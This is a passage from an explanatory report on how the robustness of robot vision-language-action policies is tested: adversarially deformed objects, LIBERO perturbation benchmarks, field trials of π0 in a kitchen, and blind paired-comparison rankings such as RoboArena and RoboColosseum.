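A drop in success would be unsurprising if the deformations were large, so Goel and colleagues also limited the average distance the handles could move. If a deformation exceeds the limit, the program scales all the movements down by the same factor. For instance, if three handles move by 1, 4 and 10 mm, the average is 5 mm, so with a limit of 2 mm the program multiplies each movement by 0.4. Under such limits, the worst shapes still reduced success by 43% to 61%.

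A fairly basic search was enough to find such shapes. For grasping, random deformations with handles chosen by a simple rule reduced success by 63%, compared with 76% for the full method. Both figures describe the worst of many shapes, so they don't show how a typical deformation affects the policy. Choosing the worst result also tends to exaggerate the drop, because some shapes score badly by chance.

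To check this on real robots, Goel and colleagues 3D-printed four of the shapes and ran 40 trials with each plug and 20 with each of the other objects. They also tested insertion policies that they had trained further in simulation on the original plug and one of the new plug shapes.

| Object | Original shape | New shape | New shape after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first new shape | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
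| USB plug, second new shape | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | not tested |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | not tested |

The plug results closely matched the simulation, where the same policy had succeeded 25% and 45% of the time with the two new shapes. RoboART could not have predicted these results, because the insertion policy receives positions instead of images. The altered plug touched the socket differently, and in one kind of failure it rotated in the gripper.

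Further training on the second new shape did not harm performance with the original plug. After training on the first, performance with that plug fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation and from 90% to 85% on the real robot, although the drop on the real robot could easily be chance. Goel and colleagues nonetheless report no harm from the further training. They also tested each policy on the new shape it had trained on. The results show that a developer can fix a known failure, but another search might find a different shape that breaks the improved policy.

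The search also doesn't estimate how often a robot will meet such a shape. It finds conditions where the success rate, s(c), is low, but the weighted average for success in use also depends on their share of use, q(c). A factory that buys all its plugs from one supplier may never handle a CrashShape, while unusual shapes matter more for a household robot that has to pick up many different bottles.

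### Unfamiliar images and failed rollouts

RoboART assumes that a policy is likely to fail when an image is unfamiliar, but Sagar and colleagues point out that a policy can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones. In nominal conditions, RoboART marks about 35% of the photographs as anomalies because the policy fails 35% of the time. Even there, the policy might succeed in many of the marked cases and fail in unmarked ones.

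*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compares detectors that try to predict failure while a robot is working. On a sorting task, two of them caught more than 90% of the failures but also raised false alarms in 80% and 74% of the successful rollouts. RoboART's task is easier because it only involves estimating an overall rate. False alarms and missed failures can cancel out in that estimate, but they won't necessarily do so in every condition.

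RoboART also covers only the start of a rollout, so it can't capture errors that compound later. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind, addresses this with a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. The policy chooses its next movement from the predicted images, and the cycle repeats. The team simulated whole eight-second rollouts this way and compared the results with more than 1,600 real rollouts on a two-armed robot.

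For the team's best policy, the video model correctly predicted that new distracting objects would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and a new object to handle the most. The videos also gave some idea of why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana instead. In another simulated scene, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block, and its gripper touched a person's hand. The team reproduced this behaviour on the real robot with props.

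The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos. People also had to judge whether each simulated rollout had succeeded. The method is therefore more useful for comparing policies or conditions than for estimating an exact success rate.

Later evidence on video models is mixed. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each evaluated in the same 90 sessions. The video model received the sequence of actions for each session. If those actions came from the real rollouts, they contained information about how the rollouts had gone, which would make prediction easier.

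*AnyRank* (2026), on the other hand, describes existing simulators and video models as only weak predictors of real performance across large and varied sets of starting conditions. A high correlation can be misleading when only a handful of policies are compared. In one of the paper's comparisons, the correlation was high because one policy performed very differently from the rest, but the predictions did not reliably rank the others.

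Developers also need to recheck any of these predictors when the policy changes. *Physical AI* notes that an updated policy may reach situations missing from the data used to validate the predictor. With RoboART, further training also changes the embeddings, so the developer has to recalculate the threshold.

All these methods depend on people to decide what to vary. Majumdar and colleagues chose RoboART's twelve conditions, Goel and colleagues decided to search through shapes, and RoboMD starts from variations that its users suspect cause failures. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a future version could begin with a few conditions and then explore others similar to those with the worst predictions. That search might move from one table height to other heights or camera positions, but probably not to a very different kind of change.

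## Robot models with near-perfect benchmark scores when the scene is altered

The grasping policy that Majumdar and colleagues tested succeeded in only about 65% of nominal rollouts. But many vision-language-action models (VLAs) score above 95% on LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark for robot arms. The same models often fail when a tester moves the camera or starts the arm in a different pose.

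### What a LIBERO score measures

LIBERO's standard test has 40 tasks in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the same objects appear in different arrangements. In the Object suite, the object to pick up changes from task to task. The tasks in the Goal suite all share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. The tasks in the Long suite have several steps. Developers usually fine-tune a VLA (train it further) on demonstrations of these tasks, then test it on the same tasks. Object positions vary a little between attempts, but the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instructions match the demonstrations.

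A score above 95% shows only that a model learned the demonstrated tasks in the demonstrated conditions. It also no longer separates good models from better ones. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six recent models through 6,000 attempts each, and all six scored between 96.5% and 98.1%.

### Seven changes to the same tasks

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept LIBERO's tasks and changed one kind of condition at a time:

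- Camera: up to twice as far away, at a different point around the scene, or turned by 2 to 10 degrees. Only the outside camera moves, not the one on the robot's wrist.
- Starting pose: different joint angles at the start, by a total of 0.1 to 0.5 radians (about 6 to 29 degrees if a single joint moves).
- Wording: instructions rewritten by a language model. "Push the plate" might become a request to "propel the flat surface used for holding food".
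- Light: a different colour, direction or strength of highlights, with or without shadows.
- Background: new textures for the walls, floor or table.
- Noise: blur, fog or distortion in the images.
- Layout: extra objects, or the target object in a new position.

The table gives success rates for five of the ten models tested, and the last row gives the average drop across all ten, in percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more precise version of OpenVLA, an open model. π0 and π0-FAST are predecessors of Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

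| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 75.8% | 70.3% |
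| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| Average loss, ten models | | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

Scores on unaltered scenes are a poor predictor of these losses. UniVLA scored one point higher than π0 on ordinary LIBERO but 54 points lower on noisy images. π0-FAST had the lowest ordinary score of the five but handled a moved camera best.

Moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, even though the arm should still do the same thing. A policy that learned to link places in the image to places on the table will therefore reach for the wrong spot, much as the Google DeepMind policy probably did when the table was raised. A new starting pose puts the arm in a situation that the demonstrations did not cover, and errors can compound from there. After a change of wallpaper, the objects still appear where they did in training and the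 old movements still work.

### Black images, blank instructions and swapped targets

Fei and colleagues investigated why several models lost only about ten points when the lighting changed. When they replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to almost zero, which showed that the models did rely on the images. With only the outside camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. The wrist camera sits close to the objects and its view changes less with the lighting, which helps explain why these models lost so little when the lighting changed. Most models without a wrist camera lost far more.

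They also tested two kinds of layout change separately. Adding objects hardly affected five of the ten models, but moving the target object caused large drops in performance. The models could evidently tell the target from other objects, but still relied on it being near its usual place.

The results for wording were the most misleading. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when its instructions were rewritten, which could mean that it interpreted the new wording correctly, relied on a few keywords, or made little use of the instructions. Reliance on keywords was unlikely, because success barely fell when some of the rewrites replaced them. To test the other two explanations, Fei and colleagues gave the model no instruction. Its success on the Object suite stayed about the same, which is possible only if the scene itself reveals the task.

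They then changed the instruction and the goal but kept the scene the same. When asked for the butter instead of the alphabet soup, the model still picked up the soup. Success on such tasks fell nearly to zero. The model had succeeded with reworded instructions because it was hardly using the words. It had used the scene as a shortcut, as the Pong agent had used the opponent's paddle.

The detailed results suggest that how much the models rely on instructions depends on the suite. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of rollouts on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite, where all the tasks share a scene. Seven of the ten models did worst on the Goal suite. The models therefore use the instructions when they need them, and unfamiliar wording makes them fail much more often. However, Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions caused a significant drop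 only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with this conclusion because a policy without instructions should have no way to tell the Goal tasks apart.

Newer models have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues also ran their six models on LIBERO-Para, a separate set of paraphrased instructions, and success rates fell from at least 96.5% to between 51.2% and 82.2%. The two wording tests ranked the models differently, so any single score for "language robustness" would depend heavily on who wrote the paraphrases.

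### Two changes at once

A robot in a new room may face a new background and a new camera position at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 rollouts for each pair, to see whether two changes together lowered performance more than their separate effects would suggest.

Write s₀₀ for the success rate without changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. If each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, then

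s₁₁ = s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀.

In this experiment, the model succeeded in 85.75% of rollouts with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera. Taking 97.1% as the unaltered rate, the formula predicts 0.8575 × 0.573 / 0.971 ≈ 50.6%. The measured rate was 37.7%.

The paper expresses the comparison as a covariance between the two changes among successful rollouts, which is negative exactly when s₁₁ is below the predicted value. s₁₁ was below that value for all 15 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. A developer who tested one change at a time would see the new background lower the success rate by about 11 points and might call it harmless, but the same background lowered it by almost 20 points once the camera had moved.

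### Newer models and changes in mid-task

The newer models are clearly better. On the final version of LIBERO-Plus, excluding changes to the wording of instructions, OpenVLA-OFT had the best average success rate of the original ten models, at about 70%. π0.5 was the best of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026, at 85.31%, which is about half the failure rate. It improved even more over π0, from 13.8% to 70.6% with a moved camera and from 6.0% to 75.1% with a new starting pose.

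Those two changes were still the hardest for the six models. Average success was 58.3% with a moved camera and 60.4% with a new starting pose, compared with 95.4% under different light. Ordinary scores were still poor predictors of performance on the altered tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest ordinary score, at 98.1%, but averaged 73.9% on the altered tasks and 40.2% with a moved camera. Wang and colleagues consider only three of the six sets of results, including π0.5's, reliable enough for strict comparison, but the pattern also holds for those three.

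Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, made changes while the robot was working, whereas LIBERO-Plus makes them before the robot starts. They ran each of 8,000 cases twice, with the same starting state and the same actions until the gripper came near an object. One run then continued normally, and the other continued after a change, such as a moved target, a shifted camera or a new obstacle. Because the two runs were identical up to that moment, any difference in average success comes from the change.

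All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA's success rate fell least, but only because it started at 26.1%. The changes turned more than half of its successes into failures. MolmoAct2 did best overall, falling from 80.3% to 66.9%. Moving the target caused the largest loss for eleven of the policies.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues varied how many actions four policies carried out between observations of the scene, and a gap of 11 to 23 points remained at every setting. More frequent observations therefore did not close the gap. X-VLA did better with less frequent observations, which fits the earlier findings on action chunking.

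In *LIBERO-VPro*, Li, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a wide range of visual problems. When they added an object of the same colour or shape as the target, most models still succeeded in about 90% of rollouts. When they moved the target and put another object in its usual place, the best model, π0.5, succeeded in 22%, and the gripper often went to the wrong object. This result also casts doubt on the models' apparent robustness to masking. They succeeded in 81% to 93% of rollouts when the researchers masked part or all of the target in the images, probably because they had memorised where it would be.

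Li and colleagues repeated some of these tests on a real arm, with ten trials per task in each condition. The first task was to pick up an object and place it, and the second was to move an object across the table. In normal conditions, π0.5 succeeded every time on both. With another object in the target's usual place, it succeeded once on the first task and never on the second. With the outside camera blacked out, it never succeeded on the first task and succeeded once on the second. These differences are far too large to be chance, even with only ten trials. Delaying the outside camera's feed reduced success to two in ten on the first task but had no effect on the second, which involves fewer steps.

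*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models with strong scores on the ordinary benchmark have large weaknesses when changes are made before or during a run.

### Mirrors

None of LIBERO-Plus's seven changes involves reflections. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added mirrors to eight tasks from RoboDojo, another simulation benchmark. They tested five policies with one upright mirror, two upright mirrors, or a mirrored tabletop. Average success across the three conditions was 10.8 to 56.7 points lower than without mirrors.

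An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so for two of the policies the researchers replaced the mirrors with plain panels of the same shape. They report how often each policy failed with the mirror but not the panel, and the reverse. The success rates with plain panels in this table follow from those counts.

| Scene | WALL-OSS | Awomo-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | 67.5% | 60.8% |
| One plain panel | 25.8% | 23.3% |
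| One mirror | 21.7% | 15.8% |
| Two plain panels | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| Two mirrors | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| Mirrored tabletop | 25.0% | 10.0% |

A single plain panel did almost as much harm as a single mirror, so reflections did not cause most of that loss. With one mirror, few failures were specific to mirrors, though at least half of those happened without the robot touching the panel or the mirror, as Liu and colleagues stress. The tests with two mirrors give better evidence, because the reflections lowered scores by a further 19 and 33 points.

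The mirrored tabletop, which adds no obstacle, reduced the success of a policy called VPP2 on three tasks from 97.8% to 4.4%. In nearly every rollout, the gripper closed on nothing and lifted. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of 40 trials without mirrors, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop.

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that controlled the robot by calling motion tools, had the smallest drop in score. It fell from 65.0% to 62.5% with one mirror, 52.5% with two and 47.5% on the mirrored tabletop. It bumped into the mirrors more often than any other policy but frequently finished the task anyway. In a separate test, which required pushing a T-shaped block away from its reflection, the model changed course after hitting the mirror and succeeded in all 15 attempts. The comparison with other policies is rough because GPT-6 Astra had only 40 rollouts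 per condition in the main test and a different limit on its attempts. Still, the ability to notice a failed action and try another seems to help in conditions that nobody trained for.

### Whether broader training data solves the problem

LIBERO's demonstrations use one camera position per scene and one starting pose, which helps explain why models trained on them depend on both. The obvious remedy is to train on data that covers many cameras, rooms, objects and robots.

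The best evidence for this comes from Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which describes tests in homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, made beds and cleared bedroom floors. The training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots like those tested, recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, data from other types of robot, and images and text from the web.

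To find out which training data mattered, the company trained versions of the model without some of the data and tested each on putting unfamiliar kinds of objects into a drawer. The full model completed 94% of the steps. This fell to 74% without web data, 49% without data from other types of robot, and 31% without data from stationary robots in other homes. The company also varied the number of places in the training data. With about 100 places, the model did nearly as well in a new place as a version trained on data from that place.

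This strongly supports training on broad data, because a policy that had only memorised its training scenes could not have done it. Physical Intelligence, the developer, ran these tests itself and counted steps instead of whole tasks, and it says that the model often makes mistakes. But π0.5 also had the best average on the altered LIBERO tasks when other researchers tested it.

Broad training data can also fix particular weaknesses. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new data contained no altered starting poses, and success with those rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the training cameras were only about five degrees from the test cameras.

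It is less clear how much broad early training protects a model later fine-tuned on narrow data. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO demonstrations from a single outside camera, with the wrist camera masked. The model scored 91.1% with the outside camera in place and 16.8% with it moved. Masking the wrist camera makes this test harder than the usual one, so the 16.8% is not comparable to the 70.6% that Wang and colleagues measured. But the diversity of π0.5's original training did not make the fine-tuned model robust to the camera move.

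Fine-tuning on more varied camera data raised success with a moved camera to 74.7%. Pairing each ordinary picture with a second view of the same moment raised it to 79.8%. Huang and colleagues then added a penalty whenever the model's planned movements differed between the two views, and success reached 87.2%. The penalty required no extra data, so how developers use varied data matters as well as how much they have. As a check, the researchers applied the penalty to pictures of different moments, and success fell to 25.8%. On a real robot, their method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4% with the camera in a position that the demonstrations had not covered.

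In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards. It did both almost perfectly but failed when told to rotate the banana, although its training had included both rotation and the banana. The researchers were promoting their own model, which did transfer the skill, and they used a small set of demonstrations. Even so, with two demonstrated tasks, a developer would hope that broad early training had taught the model to treat the verb and the noun separately.

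The success in new homes and the failures with mirrors are compatible. Homes differ in many ways, so data from 100 of them cover a wide range of layouts, lighting and furniture, and the next home mostly falls within that range. The average success rate across new homes can be high even if a few conditions cause failure nearly every time. Testers used mirrors and misplaced objects to look for those conditions. Broad data reduce the number of such conditions, but developers still have to find the ones that remain.

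### Narrow fine-tuning and large perturbations

Most of the models in these benchmarks were fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow demonstrations, so the benchmarks are not a fair test of what a VLA could do after better training. A low score on LIBERO-Plus doesn't show that the design can't handle a moved camera, and Fei and colleagues' own retraining shows that it can. But developers got their scores above 95% from models fine-tuned in the same way. The benchmark results are also relevant to users who adapt a VLA to a new robot with demonstrations from one fixed camera, which Huang and colleagues note is common.

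The size of the perturbations is a more serious problem. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but some double the camera's distance or move it most of the way round to the side. Camera shifts and lighting changes also have no common scale, so the finding that cameras matter more than lighting depends partly on how much the researchers chose to change each one. Their five difficulty levels don't help, because they assigned each task to a level by how many of four models solved it, which guarantees that success falls from level to level.

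Smaller camera shifts reduce success less, but the drop is still large. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues cut their camera shifts to a quarter of the original size, X-VLA's success with the camera already moved at the start rose from 1.3% to 36.0%, compared with 68.2% with the camera in its normal place. Huang and colleagues' single-camera version of π0.5 succeeded in 45.7% of rollouts, half its ordinary rate, when cameras had only turned by 2 to 10 degrees, as could easily happen if someone knocked a tripod.

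A smaller concern is that Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of the models solved, which makes the final benchmark somewhat harder than a random set of changes. This lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 59.7% to 56.4% with a moved camera and from 37.2% to 31.9% with a new starting pose.

π0.5's average of 85.31% also gives six kinds of change equal weight, which will match hardly anyone's use. A factory can bolt its camera to a steel frame and control the lighting, but its robot may often start from a different pose after a stoppage. In a home, the furniture moves and the sun comes round.

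## A general-purpose robot policy tested outside its developer's laboratory

LIBERO's scenes are simulated, and the researchers who altered them chose each change in advance. Real rooms can differ from a developer's laboratory in ways that nobody has listed. Outside groups could test a leading VLA in such rooms after Physical Intelligence (2025) released the trained weights of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in February 2025. One version, π0-FAST-DROID, controls a single Franka arm, a common research robot. A group at the University of Pennsylvania ran it more than 300 times in its own kitchen.

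### What the developer had reported

DROID is a public collection of demonstrations recorded with Franka arms in many different places. Earlier VLAs struggled to learn from it. They represented each part of the arm's movement at each time step as a separate token, the unit that a language model predicts, so one second of movement took 105 tokens. Neighbouring tokens were so similar that a network could do fairly well in training by repeating the last one. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) used the mathematics behind JPEG images to compress the same second into about 29 tokens, and could then train a VLA on the whole collection.

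They tested the policy on three university campuses, in rooms that were not in its training data, and gave it no further training. They report that it could competently pick up and place objects, open and close cupboards and turn on taps. They also call it far from perfect, and describe attempts in which it reached for the handle of a microwave or dishwasher but failed to open the door.

Physical Intelligence was similarly cautious when it released the weights. It wrote that π0 "may or may not work for you", but added that the DROID versions generalised quite broadly in practice.

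### Three hundred trials in a kitchen

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab call their 2025 tests a "vibe check" in *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*. They improvised tasks, rearranged objects, moved cameras and looked for awkward cases.

Some of the results impressed the researchers. The policy picked up a transparent bottle and a toy fish that blended in with the colourful board game under it. It also closed the lid of an unfamiliar type of coffee machine. People moving in view of the side camera did not disrupt it. Similarly, a person near the table had made little difference to Google DeepMind's grasping policy. The researchers chose these recordings as highlights, and the policy's average performance was much worse. It completed 24% of the pick-and-place trials, 28.5% of those with doors, drawers and lids, and 19.4% of those with cloth or paper. Across all trials, it got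 42.3% of the way through the task on average.

The policy never managed to pour water from a glass teapot. The researchers point out that the gripper may have been unable to hold the teapot firmly, so a better policy might have failed too. The wording of instructions also greatly affected success. With a toy toilet, the arm wandered about and succeeded 0% of the time when told to "Close the toilet", but succeeded 100% of the time when told to "Close the white lid of the toilet". GRASP Lab doesn't report the number of trials for the teapot or for either wording, so each figure could come from just a few attempts.

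The policy also succeeded in 58.3% of trials when told to put a can "into the red tray", but never when told to put it "into the tray". A rate of 58.3% requires at least 12 trials, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Variation in the trays and starting positions may explain part of it.

In the camera tests, the researchers asked the policy to put a pink object in a bowl and ran four trials in each condition.

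| Condition | Successes |
|---|---|
| Both cameras uncovered | 4 of 4 |
| Side camera covered partway through | 2 of 4 |
| Wrist camera covered throughout | 0 of 4 |
| Both covered at first, then uncovered | 3 of 4 |

If covering the wrist camera made no difference, chance would put all four failures in the covered trials and all four successes in the others only once in 70 times. The effect is therefore probably real, although no successes in four trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 60%. The similar result for π0.5 in *MolmoSpaces* makes a very low rate more plausible. The evidence for an effect from the side camera is much weaker, because chance alone would put both failures in that condition about one time in five.

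In another test, the researchers hid a toy pineapple and ran 12 trials per condition. The policy picked it up 8 times from among three boxes, 3 times from inside a drawer, and never from under a cloth.

### Why the arm froze or aimed too low

The policy often stopped in the middle of a task. When asked to open a drawer, it would grasp the handle and then stay still. The researchers suggest that the robot isn't moving in most of the training images that show a gripper on a handle. The policy has no memory and picks the most likely action for the current image, so it remains still. Staff at Physical Intelligence suggested choosing actions with some randomness, so that the arm would sometimes start to pull. Lazzati and colleagues saw the same kind of pause at a drawer handle in their work on action chunking.

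The policy occasionally produced tokens that the software could not convert into a movement. The software then commanded the arm to stay still, which caused some of the freezes.

The policy also made height errors. It did not lift a bottle high enough to clear the rim of a bowl, even when instructed to raise it higher. This resembles the failure with the raised table. Height errors can be dangerous near people, and the arm sometimes hit or gripped a user's hand.

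Given a string of random letters as its instruction, the policy picked up marker pens, which make up about 17% of the objects in DROID. It had evidently learned a default action from the most common objects in its training data.

These results do not contradict the developer's claims. Pertsch and colleagues had also seen sensible but unsuccessful attempts, and the two groups used different tasks, so their success rates are not comparable. The kitchen tests also identified specific conditions in which the policy failed, such as an instruction that was one or two words too short. GRASP Lab still regards a success rate of 20% to 50% on simple tasks as a major advance for a policy that people can download and run on their own robots.

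The testers had some contact with the developer. Physical Intelligence thanks several of them for demonstration videos, and Pertsch commented on a draft of their article. But they used their own robot and chose their own tests.

### Blind comparisons at seven universities

Improvised tests by different groups are hard to compare. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) organised such tests across seven universities, including Pennsylvania, without prescribing the tasks.

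1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and doesn't reveal which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The evaluator runs the first policy, restores the scene as closely as possible, and runs the second.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one was better, and explains why.

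Only the two runs within a comparison have to match. The next comparison can take place in another country with different objects.

The researchers collected 612 comparisons of seven policies, all trained on DROID data. π0-FAST-DROID was the strongest. Blind testing was important because several people, including Pertsch, had worked on both that policy and RoboArena.

The evaluators also recorded how the policy failed, and a language model summarised their comments. The policy often froze after one failed attempt, held on to objects it should have released, and had trouble with tools. It moved when told to "do absolutely nothing". Unlike the small robot arm described earlier, it also did worse in dim light, but the evaluators did not vary the light independently of other conditions.

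The preferences contained some information that the progress scores did not include. The two did not match in 11% of comparisons, often because both policies got equally far but one moved more decisively.

### How paired results become a ranking

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ. The probability that policy A beats policy B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)),

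so the odds that A wins are e^(θ_A − θ_B) to 1. A computer program looks for the abilities that make the recorded results most likely.

The model can rank policies that no evaluator has compared directly. Suppose policy A wins six of nine comparisons with B, and B wins six of nine with C, but A and C are never compared. The odds are 2 to 1 in both pairings, so each gap in ability is ln 2, or about 0.69. The gap between A and C is then about 1.39, which means odds of 4 to 1, so A should beat C 80% of the time.

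Suppose A and C do meet nine times, and A wins only six instead of the expected 7.2. No set of abilities fits all three results exactly. The best fit gives A a 61% chance of beating B and a 72% chance of beating C.

The model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which is a poor assumption when evaluators choose their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended it to group tasks by difficulty, which their method infers from the preferences alone. In their version, A wins when it would solve the task and B would not. If A solves a task 80% of the time and B 50%, A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and B wins with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. On a harder task, with success rates of 8% and 5%, these probabilities drop to 7.6% and 4.6%, so most comparisons reveal little about which policy is better.

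### Paired comparisons against a fixed test

Atreya and colleagues needed a reference ranking to judge the other rankings against, so after each comparison they asked the evaluator to run the other five policies on the same task. This made 4,284 rollouts in total, and they ranked the seven policies by their average progress over all of them.

RoboArena then compared this reference with two methods that took less work, its own paired comparisons and the fixed test that Pertsch and colleagues had used for DROID policies. The fixed test had 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per policy, in a narrower set of environments. The paired comparisons came significantly closer to the reference ranking, and about 100 were enough for a good result. Taking difficulty into account improved the ranking further.

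The comparison favours RoboArena because two sevenths of the rollouts behind the reference came from its own paired comparisons, and the rest took place in the same rooms with the same tasks. The fixed test had no such overlap. It is unclear how much the pairing mattered, because averaging the progress scores from the same comparisons also worked well. The variety of tasks and rooms probably explains most of RoboArena's advantage. Even so, a user who wants to know how policies will rank in many different rooms has reason to distrust a fixed test with 17 tasks.

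### Paid operators at 124 sites

RoboArena used only one type of robot and relied on researchers who had other work to do. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hired up to 30 full-time operators and tested robots in offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, the operators made 5,699 blind paired comparisons at 124 sites, without training the policies for the tasks.

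The comparisons covered five VLAs (π0.5, GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2) and three general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). The general models received camera images and the robot's joint positions, and returned one target position at a time. They had no robot demonstrations to learn from and were limited to 30 calls per trial.

To rank the systems, the researchers used whether each one completed the task, instead of the evaluators' preferences. Their model gives a policy of ability θ a probability of

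1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

of completing a task of difficulty β. A policy has a 50% chance on a task that matches its ability and a 27% chance on one that is a full unit harder. Evaluators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, and the model used the ratings as a starting estimate of β, which the results could then change.

Two of the general models did surprisingly well. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated ability on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the SO-101, a cheap single arm, and the YAM, a two-armed robot. In 901 direct comparisons between a general model and a VLA, the general model made more progress in 394, the VLA made more in 265, and the two tied in 242. Grok 4.7 did worse than the VLAs it was compared with, by an average of 7.5 percentage points.

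An operator could probably tell a general model from a VLA, because the general models paused much longer between movements. Some of the researchers had also helped build MolmoAct2, which had the best estimated relative score among the VLAs in all six task categories. On two of the robots, the VLAs had learned from data collected for MolmoAct2, and that data may have suited that model.

Even the highly ranked systems were unreliable, and none completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. The success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty to 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

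### Different robots, different rankings

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well the policies perform when developers can prepare them for the tasks. They chose five tasks for each of four robots, the fourth being the Unitree G1, a humanoid. They recorded 100 demonstrations of each task at the test site, fine-tuned all five VLAs on the same recordings, and ran 25 trials per policy and task. The table gives average progress, with the success rate in brackets.

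| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.4% (77.6%) | 91.2% (84.0%) | 97.2% (93.6%) | 16.3% (0%) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 89.0% (82.4%) | 56.4% (42.4%) | 52.6% (20.0%) | 22.7% (0%) |
| MolmoAct2 | 71.8% (59.2%) | 78.2% (54.4%) | 72.1% (49.6%) | 19.8% (0%) |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 55.2% (36.8%) | 59.4% (40.8%) | 48.3% (30.4%) | 23.2% (0%) |
| G0.5 | 58.8% (40.0%) | 44.8% (16.0%) | 89.1% (75.2%) | 13.3% (0%) |

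Two of the YAM averages include trials that were scored as failures without being run. For safety reasons, operators stopped GR00T N1.7 after nine trials on one task and LingBot-VLA v2 after one trial on another.

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For m rankings of n policies,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S measures how far the policies' rank totals spread around their average. Ranked by progress on the four robots, π0.5 came 2nd, 1st, 1st and 4th, a total of 8. GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 each total 11, LingBot-VLA v2 totals 14 and G0.5 totals 16. The average is 12, so S = 16 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 38, and W = 456 / 1,920 ≈ 0.24.

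This is very weak agreement, since four random rankings would average 0.25. Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, where the ranking only separates policies that all failed. Without the humanoid, W rises to 0.51, while three random rankings would average 0.33. Five policies are too few to say much more. Each robot also had its own tasks, so the disagreement may not come from the robots themselves.

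Results also varied between tasks on the same robot. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer far enough but put the marker in its holder in 88% of trials.

### Reversals after fine-tuning

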